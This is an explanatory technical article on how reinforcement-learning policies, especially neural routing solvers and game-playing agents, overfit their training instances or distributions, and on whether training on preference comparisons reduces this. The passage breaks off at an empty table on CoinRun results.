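# Overfitting of reinforcement-learning policies to their training distribution, and whether training on preference comparisons reduces it

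## Policies, rewards and two kinds of overfitting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action, and in current practice the policy is a neural network. Engineers train policies to play video games, steer robots, plan deliveries and write text. Policies in all of these fields often overfit, which means they do well on the problems they practised on but worse on problems that differ from them.

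Consider a network that plans a round trip through 100 cities. The task is the travelling salesperson problem (TSP): find the shortest loop that visits every city exactly once and ends where it began. With 100 cities there are about $4.7\times10^{155}$ different loops. One concrete map, a list of 100 pairs of coordinates, is an instance. The network reads the map and then chooses a next city over and over until none remain, giving each unvisited city a probability and drawing one. The probability of a whole tour $\tau$ on a map $x$ is therefore a product over the steps:

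$$\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\pi_\theta(a_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(a_2\mid x,a_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(a_{100}\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{99})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on are the cities in the order the network picks them. Each factor depends on the map and on the tour so far. A network that builds a tour one city at a time is a neural routing solver.

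For a policy that builds tours, the reward is minus the length of the finished tour, so shorter tours get higher rewards. The return is the total reward over one attempt. In a game, this can be the sum of points over thousands of moves, but a tour's only reward comes at the end, so the return is equal to that reward. Trial and error suits the problem because scoring a tour is easy and finding the best one is hard. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *POMO* for preferring reinforcement learning to training on solved examples.

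Deliveries usually need more than one loop. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on what a vehicle can carry. Every loop starts and ends at the depot, a vehicle visits each customer exactly once, and the total demand on a loop must not exceed the vehicle's capacity. The aim is again to minimize total distance. Kwon and colleagues use 100 customers who each want between 1 and 9 units, and a vehicle that holds 50, so a typical solution needs at least ten loops.

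### The objective

Nobody wants a network that solves one map. The usual practice is to generate training maps at random, most often by scattering the cities uniformly over a square with sides of length 1. That source of maps is the training distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward over maps from $\mathcal{D}$ and over the tours that the policy draws on them:

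$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,\tau)\big]$$

The same idea covers games and robots, with somewhat more machinery. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work with an extended version, the contextual Markov decision process. It adds a context $c$, which stays constant within an attempt and changes only between attempts. For the tour planner the context is the map. For a game with computer-generated levels it is the random seed from which the generator builds the level. Writing $\mathcal{M}_c$ for the task that context $c$ produces, the expected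 return of a policy is

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M}_c)\big]$$

Testing on unfamiliar problems then means keeping the policy and replacing the contexts. Because the context may also alter the reward function, new contexts can change the maps, the reward function, or both. Moving the cities into tight clusters changes the maps, but the reward is still the negative of the route length. Adding a penalty for left turns changes the reward function, even if the maps stay the same.

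### REINFORCE, baselines and GRPO

To raise $J$, most routing solvers use some form of REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy samples tours, and each sampled tour becomes more or less likely according to how well it scored:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[(r(x,\tau)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big]$$

As in $J$, the average runs over training maps and the tours that the policy draws on them. The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would make tour $\tau$ more likely. The bracketed term in front of it, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of the typical score on this map. Every reward in the example is negative, so without a baseline every sampled tour would lose probability, the long ones a little faster than the short ones. This works on average, but the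 updates are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all tours sum to one whatever the weights are, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ zero.

Where should the baseline come from? Kool, van Hoof and Welling, in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018), keep a frozen copy of the policy, let it build a tour greedily (always taking the most probable city), and use that tour's length. When a statistical test shows that the current policy has become better than the copy, the current policy replaces it. Kwon and colleagues found a drawback: sampled tours seldom beat greedy ones, so most advantages come out negative. Their alternative is to build 100 tours of the same map, one from each starting city, and take the mean reward of the group as the baseline. Tours that beat their siblings gain probability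 and the others lose it. (For independent samples, including a tour in its own baseline shrinks the average update slightly, without changing its direction.)

Language-model training has a close relative of this method. Here the instance is a prompt, the policy is the language model, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and scores them all. It then subtracts the group mean and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

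$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. GRPO modifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does not need this network. As first published, GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift away from a reference model. Both parts can be changed without changing the advantage formula. *OR Else* (2026), for example, keeps the formula and replaces the limit.

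To see what the division does, suppose the policy builds four tours of one map early in training, and four more once it is much better.

| Lengths of the four tours | Advantage, group-mean baseline | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8.80, 8.90, 9.00, 9.30 | +0.20, +0.10, 0, −0.30 | +1.07, +0.53, 0, −1.60 |
| 7.88, 7.89, 7.90, 7.93 | +0.02, +0.01, 0, −0.03 | +1.07, +0.53, 0, −1.60 |

With the group-mean baseline alone, the learning signal shrinks tenfold as the tours become more alike. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats this shrinkage as a central obstacle for routing solvers. GRPO removes the overall scale of the rewards but keeps their relative spacing, so the worst tour still gets more weight than the second best because it lies further from the mean. GRPO is therefore still a reward-trained method, meaning one that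 weights its updates by numerical reward, even though it scores answers relative to one another.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, since their rewards vary little. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a question, each scoring 1 if correct and 0 if not. If the update only subtracts the mean, the absolute advantages with one correct answer add up to 44% of their total with four correct. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that to 66%. The same paper proposes removing both this division and a separate adjustment for answer length, which leaves something very like the group-mean baseline.

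### Two ways to measure the loss

The generalization gap is the average return on training instances minus the average return on held-out instances. An agent that averages 9 coins per level on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 3. Kirk and colleagues recommend reading the gap only alongside test performance. An agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero, and if the test levels are easier than the training levels, the gap can be small even when the agent generalizes poorly.

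Routing needs another measure, because some maps simply have shorter best tours than others. The optimality gap is the percentage by which a solution costs more than the best known solution to the same instance. On uniform maps of 100 cities, Kwon and colleagues give an average optimal length of 7.76. A network trained with the greedy baseline, building one greedy tour per map, averaged 8.03, an optimality gap of about 3.5%. The same architecture, trained their way and tested in the same manner, got down to 1.07%. (Their way also uses 100 tours per map in training where the other uses one, so the baseline is not the only difference.)

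Suppose the network that averages 8.03 is tested on clustered maps, where its tours average 4.40 and the best tours average 4.00 (both invented figures). Its optimality gap rises from 3.5% to 10%, so it performs worse on the unfamiliar maps. But its return rises from −8.03 to −4.40, and the generalization gap is −3.63, so both of these measures wrongly suggest an improvement.

For TSP instances of this size, an exact solver provides the reference solution. For the CVRP, the reference usually comes from another heuristic, which makes gaps from different papers hard to compare. LKH3 and HGS are both common reference solvers, but in Pan and colleagues' tests with 100 customers, LKH3 was 0.55% worse than HGS.

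### Memorised levels and familiar maps

Games provide the clearest case of overfitting to instances, which means doing well on the particular instances seen in training and worse on new ones from the same source. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, a set of games with procedurally generated levels. In the standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, an average of 125,000 steps per level, and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. With that much practice on so few levels, an agent can learn to jump when it sees a certain background, without learning to look for the pit, and this would not show in its training score.

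A routing solver has no opportunity to memorise its training maps. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* trains its network on new random maps at every step. Kwon and colleagues generated 100,000 maps per epoch (one round of training) for up to 2,000 epochs, or up to 200 million maps in total. Such a network almost never trains on the same map twice, so it should do about as well on a new uniform map as on the ones it trained on.

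The policy can still specialise in the kind of map it was trained on. All 200 million maps came from one source, and maps from one source resemble each other. With 100 cities spread uniformly over the unit square, for instance, a city's nearest neighbour is on average only about 0.05 away. A policy could learn to treat any long hop as a mistake, which would help on uniform maps and seldom hurt. But on a map with five dense clusters separated by empty space, every good tour contains several long hops, and their timing matters a great deal. Overfitting to a distribution means doing well on new instances from the training source and worse on instances from a different source. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *MixRoute* that such solvers have largely learned statistical regularities of the training distribution instead of the structure that all routing problems share.

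Game-playing agents can overfit in both ways. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents overfit heavily to fixed sets of levels, and that generating new levels throughout training overcomes this. But the agents could then overfit "on a higher level", to the kind of level that the generator tends to produce. An unlimited supply of new training instances prevents memorisation, but doesn't help an agent if they all come from the wrong distribution.

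The test set determines which kind of overfitting an experiment can detect. Procgen's protocol tests policies on levels from the same generator as the training levels, so it measures overfitting to instances. Training a solver on uniform maps and testing it on clustered ones without further training measures zero-shot transfer, and a large drop in performance suggests overfitting to the training distribution.

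### The claim about comparisons

Pan and colleagues propose Preference Optimization (PO), a method that trains routing solvers on preference comparisons. A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same instance is better, but not by how much. A tour of length 7.8 is preferred to one of length 7.9 in the same way as to one of length 12. Most of their paper concerns faster training and shorter tours on the kinds of map seen in training. They make their claim about overfitting in a few sentences of an appendix, next to a zero-shot test on five distributions not seen in training.

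They write that models trained purely with reinforcement learning "tend to overfit to the training data distribution" and "may struggle with different reward functions in new distributions". They say that training with PO helps to mitigate this by "avoiding the need for ground-truth reward signals".

Some of this wording is imprecise. In the routing tests, the reward function is the negative of the tour's length on every map, and only the positions of the cities differ. PO also still uses the true reward, because the program has to measure both tours to know which is shorter, but the training discards the size of the difference.

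The claim that the numerical reward causes the overfitting is also open to dispute. As evidence of overfitting, Pan and colleagues cite *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which reports that learned solvers get drastically worse on unfamiliar tasks. But Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training on a single problem size and a single distribution, and they criticise neural methods in general, including solvers that learn from solved examples and use no reward. Yi and colleagues instead focus on the network's design. They trained only on uniform maps, changed only the layers that rescale the network's internal signals, and report strong zero-shot transfer. If the narrow range of training maps is the main cause, a comparison-trained solver that sees only uniform maps should specialise to them too.

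## Why maximising reward on the training distribution does not fix behaviour elsewhere

Research on games and simulated robots points to at least five ways a policy can score well in training and badly afterwards. Only some of them could affect a routing solver that sees a new map at every step.

### Many policies tie in training

The training objective $J(\theta)$ is an average over maps from $\mathcal{D}$, so a map that $\mathcal{D}$ almost never produces barely affects it. If a few patches together cover a tenth of the unit square, the probability that all 100 cities of a uniform map land inside them is $0.1^{100}=10^{-100}$. Kwon and colleagues trained on at most 200 million maps, so their training almost certainly included no such map. Two policies could build completely different tours on these maps, but if they built the same tours on all others, their values of $J$ would agree to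 more than 90 decimal places.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, and compared the copies on stress tests, which are data sets that differ from the training data in some chosen way. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, copies that did equally well on the held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. None of these models used reinforcement learning, so the problem is not specific to it.

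D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which makes models trained the same way fail in different ways, from a structural conflict between training and use. In one example of such a conflict, a skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had already marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, so every model trained this way should fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

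Routing looks more like underspecification. A perfect tour planner would be best on both uniform and clustered maps, so a solver doesn't have to do worse on one kind to do well on the other, although a network of limited size might still gain by specialising. If solvers that differ only in their random seed get very different results on clustered maps, one run of each training method can't show which method transfers better.

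When several policies score equally well on the training objective, something else in the training must determine which one it produces. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a small case for REINFORCE. In each episode, the policy sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Its preference for action 1 is the sum of a part that depends on the context and a constant part. If action 1 is right in 90% of episodes, raising the constant part increases the average reward, even though it makes the policy less responsive to the context. The paper proves that training converges to a policy that follows the context if the mix of tasks is balanced enough. With an unbalanced mix, the policy acquires a general preference for one action and generalizes poorly to other mixes. More episodes from the same source won't remove the imbalance. Preference comparisons might not either, since action 1 would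 also win the comparison in 90% of episodes.

Kirk and colleagues call improving generalization an underspecified goal unless it comes with assumptions about which unseen instances matter. A change that improves performance on one family of instances could worsen it on another.

### A fully visible problem can still hide something

A policy that is only slightly wrong on new instances can still do much worse on them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, using the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent can't see everything that determines the effects of its actions, as in a card game where the other players' hands are hidden.

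A video game that shows the whole screen is not a POMDP in the ordinary sense. But a limited set of training levels leaves open several accounts of how a new level works. The agent sees every pixel of the new level without knowing which account is true, so for practical purposes part of the level is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Its objective is

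$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\text{training data})}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M})\big]$$

where $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\text{training data})$ is the belief, after training, about which task the agent now faces. The agent has to choose one policy for all the tasks it still considers possible. The policy that was best in training can be a bad choice.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent guesses a picture's label, pays a penalty if it is wrong, and guesses again until it is right. Suppose that a new picture leaves two possibilities, a shirt with belief 0.6 and a coat with belief 0.4. A policy without memory sees the same picture after each mistake, so it guesses with the same probabilities every time. If it picks the true label with probability $q$, it needs $1/q$ guesses on average.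 With $q$ as the probability of guessing "shirt", the expected number of guesses is

$$\frac{0.6}{q}+\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/(1-q)=\sqrt{0.6}/\sqrt{0.4}$. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, which gives 0.55 for "shirt" and 0.45 for "coat". The average number of guesses is then $(\sqrt{0.6}+\sqrt{0.4})^2\approx1.98$.

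| Way of guessing | Right on first guess | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 60% | No finite average: 40% of the time it never succeeds |
| In proportion to belief (0.60, 0.40) | 52% | 2.00 |
| In proportion to square roots (0.55, 0.45) | 51% | 1.98 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" (needs memory) | 60% | 1.40 |

An ordinary classifier gets only one guess, so it should always answer "shirt" and doesn't need to track its uncertainty. The guessing agent should spread its guesses over several labels when it is uncertain, but its training doesn't teach it to. On pictures it has already learned, it gets the most reward by giving the correct label all of the probability. Nothing in the training penalises a network for being just as certain about new pictures.

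Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be almost certain to be the optimal one and still do worse on average than random actions. For example, an agent with 99% belief in one of ten labels might guess that label for ever. If the label is wrong, the agent never finishes, so its expected penalty is infinite, whereas random guessing needs ten guesses on average. The result depends on how long the agent can stay stuck. If the episode stops after 20 guesses, the 99% agent averages about 1.2 guesses and easily beats random guessing. The agent that always answers "shirt" at 60% belief averages 8.6 guesses.

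Their remedy trains several policies on different subsets of the levels and links them, so that the combined policy spreads its probability across actions where the individual policies differ. This improved scores on unseen Procgen levels, as expected from their argument. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the same framework to agents that learn from a fixed log of data. It notes that adaptation has a drawback, because the agent has to spend part of each test episode finding out which task it is in.

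That paper also distinguishes the epistemic POMDP, in which there is one real environment and the agent merely lacks data about it, from problems in which the environment truly varies. More data won't help if the agent can't see the variation. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example with two actions and a hidden switch, where the reward is 1 if the action and the switch differ and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the switch can't tell which action is better. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves a similar limit for machines whose motors run backwards in some episodes: a policy that sees only the current state can't make progress with both normal and reversed motors. A policy with memory can, because it can observe what its first few actions do.

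*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two controllers that learned to copy human movements on a simulated humanoid robot. One trained under normal conditions, and the other trained under many strengths of wind and gravity without any means of inferring them. The second controller averaged its actions over the conditions and did worse than the first, even under the kinds of conditions it had trained on. Adding a component that infers the conditions recovered much of the loss. More varied training can therefore reduce performance if the policy can't tell the conditions apart.

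A route planner is much less exposed to these problems because it receives every city's coordinates and the rule for measuring a tour never changes. The program also prevents it from choosing a city twice, so it can't repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

### Features that work only on the training levels

A policy can also rely on the wrong parts of its observations. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving to the right. They then made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. Each level ran the same way every time, so the numbers in the corner tracked the agent's progress. An agent given only the scoreboard as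 input still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The mean reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard was therefore reducing reward on unseen levels somewhat, but covering it improved reward by only about a tenth, so there may be other causes, including the clouds, which stayed on the screen.

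They call this observational overfitting: the agent fits features of the observation that have no bearing on how the game works. To isolate it, they built a linear control task in which levels differ only in appearance. The true state $s$ is a list of 100 numbers. The agent observes $W_c s$, an encoding that is the same on every level, alongside $W_\theta s$, a list of 1,000 numbers whose encoding changes with the level $\theta$. Both encodings preserve all the information in $s$, in the sense that $W_c^\top W_c=W_\theta^\top W_\theta=I$. If the best action is $Ps$, then on a single training level the policy

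$$a=\alpha\,P\,W_c^\top(W_c s)+(1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\theta^\top(W_\theta s)=Ps$$

is optimal for every value of $\alpha$. On another level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}s$, which is generally wrong. Only $\alpha=1$ is safe, and the training reward is the same for all of them. This is underspecification in its plainest form.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent from random initial weights can't remove the unwanted term. In experiments on the full version, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Extra linear layers don't enlarge the set of policies the network can represent, but they reduced the gap by changing which of the tied policies training reached.

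More varied training can stop a policy from relying on a bad feature by making that feature useless. In a toy game from *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the coin always lies to the right on red backgrounds and to the left on cyan ones, so an agent can collect it by looking at the colour. This shortcut stops working if coins appear on both sides in both colours. *Representation Convergence* also proves a lower bound on a policy's average return over all possible appearances of a game. This bound rises as the policy becomes less sensitive to appearance. The penalties that separate it from the bound for training are proportional to $1-Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the appearances that training covers, so they vanish with full coverage. Raising this bound doesn't prove that actual performance improves, however, and the proof assumes that levels differ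 only in appearance.

### Value estimates that depend on the level

Many game-playing agents get their baseline from a critic, a second output that estimates the value of a state, the return the agent can expect from there on. The policy and the critic often share most of their network, which saves computation, but Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the policy and the critic need different information.

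"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game, that open with essentially the same scene on different backgrounds. Moving right is correct in both. But the paper's agent finished one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the reward of 10 for reaching the goal counts for less the later it comes. If each step of delay took off 1%, the opening scene would be worth 7.86 in the short level and 6.05 in the long one. The scene doesn't show how long the level is, so to predict both values accurately, the critic has to recognise the level, for instance by its black or blue background. The layers that the critic shares with the policy then represent the background, and the policy can come to depend on it too.

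Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new levels but had less accurate value estimates at the end of training. This correlation alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, since a larger set of levels could both make values harder to memorise and make policies more general.

Raileanu and Fergus's experiments with the network's design are more persuasive. Giving the policy its own network doesn't work by itself, because the policy's learning signal is too sparse and noisy for learning from images. So they also trained the separate policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead of the value of the state. Because the advantage is relative, it depends less on how many steps remain. On four games, this agent did better on unseen levels than either a version whose separate policy network predicted values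 or a version that used one network to predict both values and advantages. Phasic Policy Gradient, a method that feeds value information into the policy network, scored higher than this agent on Procgen's training levels but lower on unseen ones. Raileanu and Fergus say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by measuring how much information a network's internal features carry about which training level the agent is playing. When the policy and critic had separate networks, the policy's features carried 20% less of this information than shared features did, and the critic's carried 35% more, as Raileanu and Fergus would predict. But the policy's features also carried 37% more information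 about values once the networks were separate, so value information isn't harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from the details that identify a level.

Garcin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;D\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(Z_A;L)}{|L|}}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ is the width of the range in which all values lie, and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the policy's features carry about the level. That information can't exceed $\ln|L|$, the amount needed to identify the level. Even at that maximum, the limit is about 23% of $D$ with 200 levels and 4% with 10,000. The limit applies only to new levels from the same generator, so a policy whose features carry no information about the level could still fail on levels from another one.

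Greedy baselines, group-mean baselines and GRPO all do without a critic, so any overfitting in policies trained with them must have another cause.

### Places the policy stops visiting

Unlike a typical classifier, a policy collects its own training data, so as it improves, it spends less and less time in situations that good play avoids. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows the consequences on a 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in the same corner and has to reach an adjacent one, and it is then tested from a different starting corner. The agent stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each move from each square. Because it has no neural network, shared layers and misleading visual features can't explain a failure.

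Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One agent took its best known move most of the time and a random move otherwise. The other followed an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, choosing the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return for move $a$ from square $s$, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried that move there, $t$ is the total number of steps so far, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried moves get a large bonus. Both agents quickly found the best route from the training start. From the test start, the UCB agent reliably took the best route in 100 repetitions, while the other agent did worse and its results varied much more. The two had the same training score and differed only in what they had learned about the rest of the grid.

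A version of this idea for neural networks nearly tripled the median test score of an existing agent on Procgen. But the grid example doesn't fully explain that result, because its test start was a square the agent could have visited in training, whereas an unseen Procgen level may share no screens with the training levels. *Explore-Go* (2024) raises this objection, and *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that also covers new levels.

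In their example, the agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. Along the optimal paths, colour predicts the right move perfectly, so the policy can learn a rule such as "on red, go left". If the agent also explores the other arms in every level, each colour appears with every correct move and the rule stops working. This removes a misleading feature of the kind that Song and colleagues studied, which should help even on a background colour the agent has never seen.

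In a larger maze called Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random moves to an agent's training data. Its training score hardly changed and its score on new levels rose slightly, although its value estimates became less accurate. When they instead began each training episode with a period of pure exploration, scores on new levels rose much further and the estimates stayed accurate. They suggest that broad coverage and accurate estimates both matter, but acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

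Learning by trial and error also has the advantage that the policy sees the results of its own mistakes. An agent that imitates an expert sees only the states the expert visits in training, so small errors can later take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), a case study of visual navigation, attributes reinforcement learning's better generalization partly to such mistakes.

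For a routing solver, the state is a partly built tour. Kwon and colleagues start one tour from every city, which adds some variety, but the solver chooses every city after the first. On a clustered map, it might leave one city of a cluster unvisited and have to return for it later. If it seldom made that kind of mistake while training on uniform maps, it had few chances to learn how to recover from it.

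### What an endless supply of maps removes

Training on new random maps at every step weakens some of the five causes and leaves others intact.

| Cause | Does it affect other kinds of learning? | Does it persist with unlimited instances from one source? |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between policies | Yes, any learner | Yes, for instances from other sources |
| Hidden uncertainty | Any learner can be unsure, but repeating a mistake is costly mainly in tasks with many steps | For other sources, or where the agent can't see what varies |
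| Misleading features | Yes, any learner | Only features that hold across the whole source |
| Level-specific value estimates | No, they require a critic that shares layers with the policy | Mostly not |
| Self-collected data | Imitation learning has a similar problem | Yes |

Raileanu and Fergus found that, in one Ninja level, an agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost in a straight line with the number of steps taken, as if the predictions were based on how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

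Jiang and colleagues also tested their exploration method on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Changing only how an existing agent explored raised its score after a million steps from 4.3% to 11.7%, so exploration matters even when the supply of training worlds is unlimited. But the test worlds came from the same generator, so the result shows faster learning and doesn't show how either agent would perform in other kinds of worlds.

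On uniform maps, a misleading feature would have to be a pattern that holds across the whole training distribution, such as the rarity of long hops. Learning from comparisons would not remove that pattern or give the solver practice with clustered maps. It could, however, lead training to a different policy among those that earn the same training reward, as the extra layers did for Song and colleagues. Only experiments can show whether that policy would do better or worse on clustered maps.

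## Measured overfitting in games and simulated control

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on, though they knew an agent could score well on such a test by memorising moves. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called Brute, which searched for good sequences of button presses without looking at the screen and beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers usually guarded against memorisation by adding random variation to the test, such as a random starting position, because a memorised sequence would then fail. In 2018, several groups instead used separate levels for training and testing, and found overfitting that random variation had not revealed.

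### Mazes that agents can only memorise

Zhang and colleagues built a maze game in which some objects add points and others subtract them. The best possible score is 2.1 in every maze. A random seed determines each maze, so they could train agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and test them on other mazes.

They also ran a version in which memorising the mazes was the only way to score well. Each object's value in a training maze had a 50% chance of being reversed, and any reversal stayed in place whenever that maze came up again. An object's appearance therefore did not indicate whether it was worth collecting. The test mazes kept their normal values.

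| Training mazes | Normal values: training score | Normal values: new mazes | Random values: training score | Random values: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These are averages over the three best agents in each condition, on the simplest type of maze. With normal values, the training score is perfect in every row, so it can't be used to predict that the agents trained on 10 mazes will fail on new ones. With random values, the networks memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, and a good part of 10,000. But the same kind of network, trained on 10,000 mazes with normal values, played new ones perfectly, so a network that can memorise mazes doesn't necessarily rely on doing so.

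Zhang and colleagues tried the usual safeguards against overfitting: random starting positions and sticky actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Training with these safeguards raised test scores slightly at best, and agents could still fit the random values almost perfectly. Testing with sticky actions on the training mazes barely distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000, because the overfitted agents coped with small disturbances in mazes they knew and failed only in new ones.

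The network's design also affected generalization. After training on 1,000 normal mazes, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, scored 2.0 on new mazes. Fully connected networks, which have to learn each position separately, scored 1.6. Both had perfect training scores, so this is another case in which something other than the reward determined the difference in performance on new mazes.

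### Worse than random

An agent trained on a single level can score lower on unfamiliar levels than one that acts randomly. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* tested this on a version of *The Legend of Zelda* in which the player has to find a key and leave through a door without being killed. Agents trained on one human-designed level averaged 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the four other human-designed levels they averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58, while an agent pressing random buttons averaged 0.17, −0.11, −0.07 and 0.18. The experimenters repeated this with a different training level and also tested both groups of trained agents on two sets of computer-generated levels. The trained agents scored below the random one in seven of the twelve tests on unfamiliar levels.

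The number of training levels needed depends heavily on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of starting situations in simulated control tasks. A robot arm that throws a ball into a box learned to hit boxes in new places after practising with only five starting situations. When there were five boxes and the arm was told which one to hit, it still overfitted with 100 starting situations. They also trained agents to identify pictures by uncovering one patch at a time, and a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training pictures. They attribute this to natural images containing many irrelevant patterns that an agent can overfit to, whereas the standard simulators contain few.

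### CoinRun and Procgen

The most precise measurements come from CoinRun, a game built for the purpose, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the left edge of a level and has to reach a coin at the right edge without touching an obstacle. (The coin is always at the right edge, so the scores don't distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that just runs right.) The game generates each level from a seed. Nine agents trained for 256 million steps each, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on a new level every time. The whole experiment ran five times. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the agent that always got new levels saw about two million of them, once each. That implies an agent with 100 levels played each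 one about 20,000 times.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
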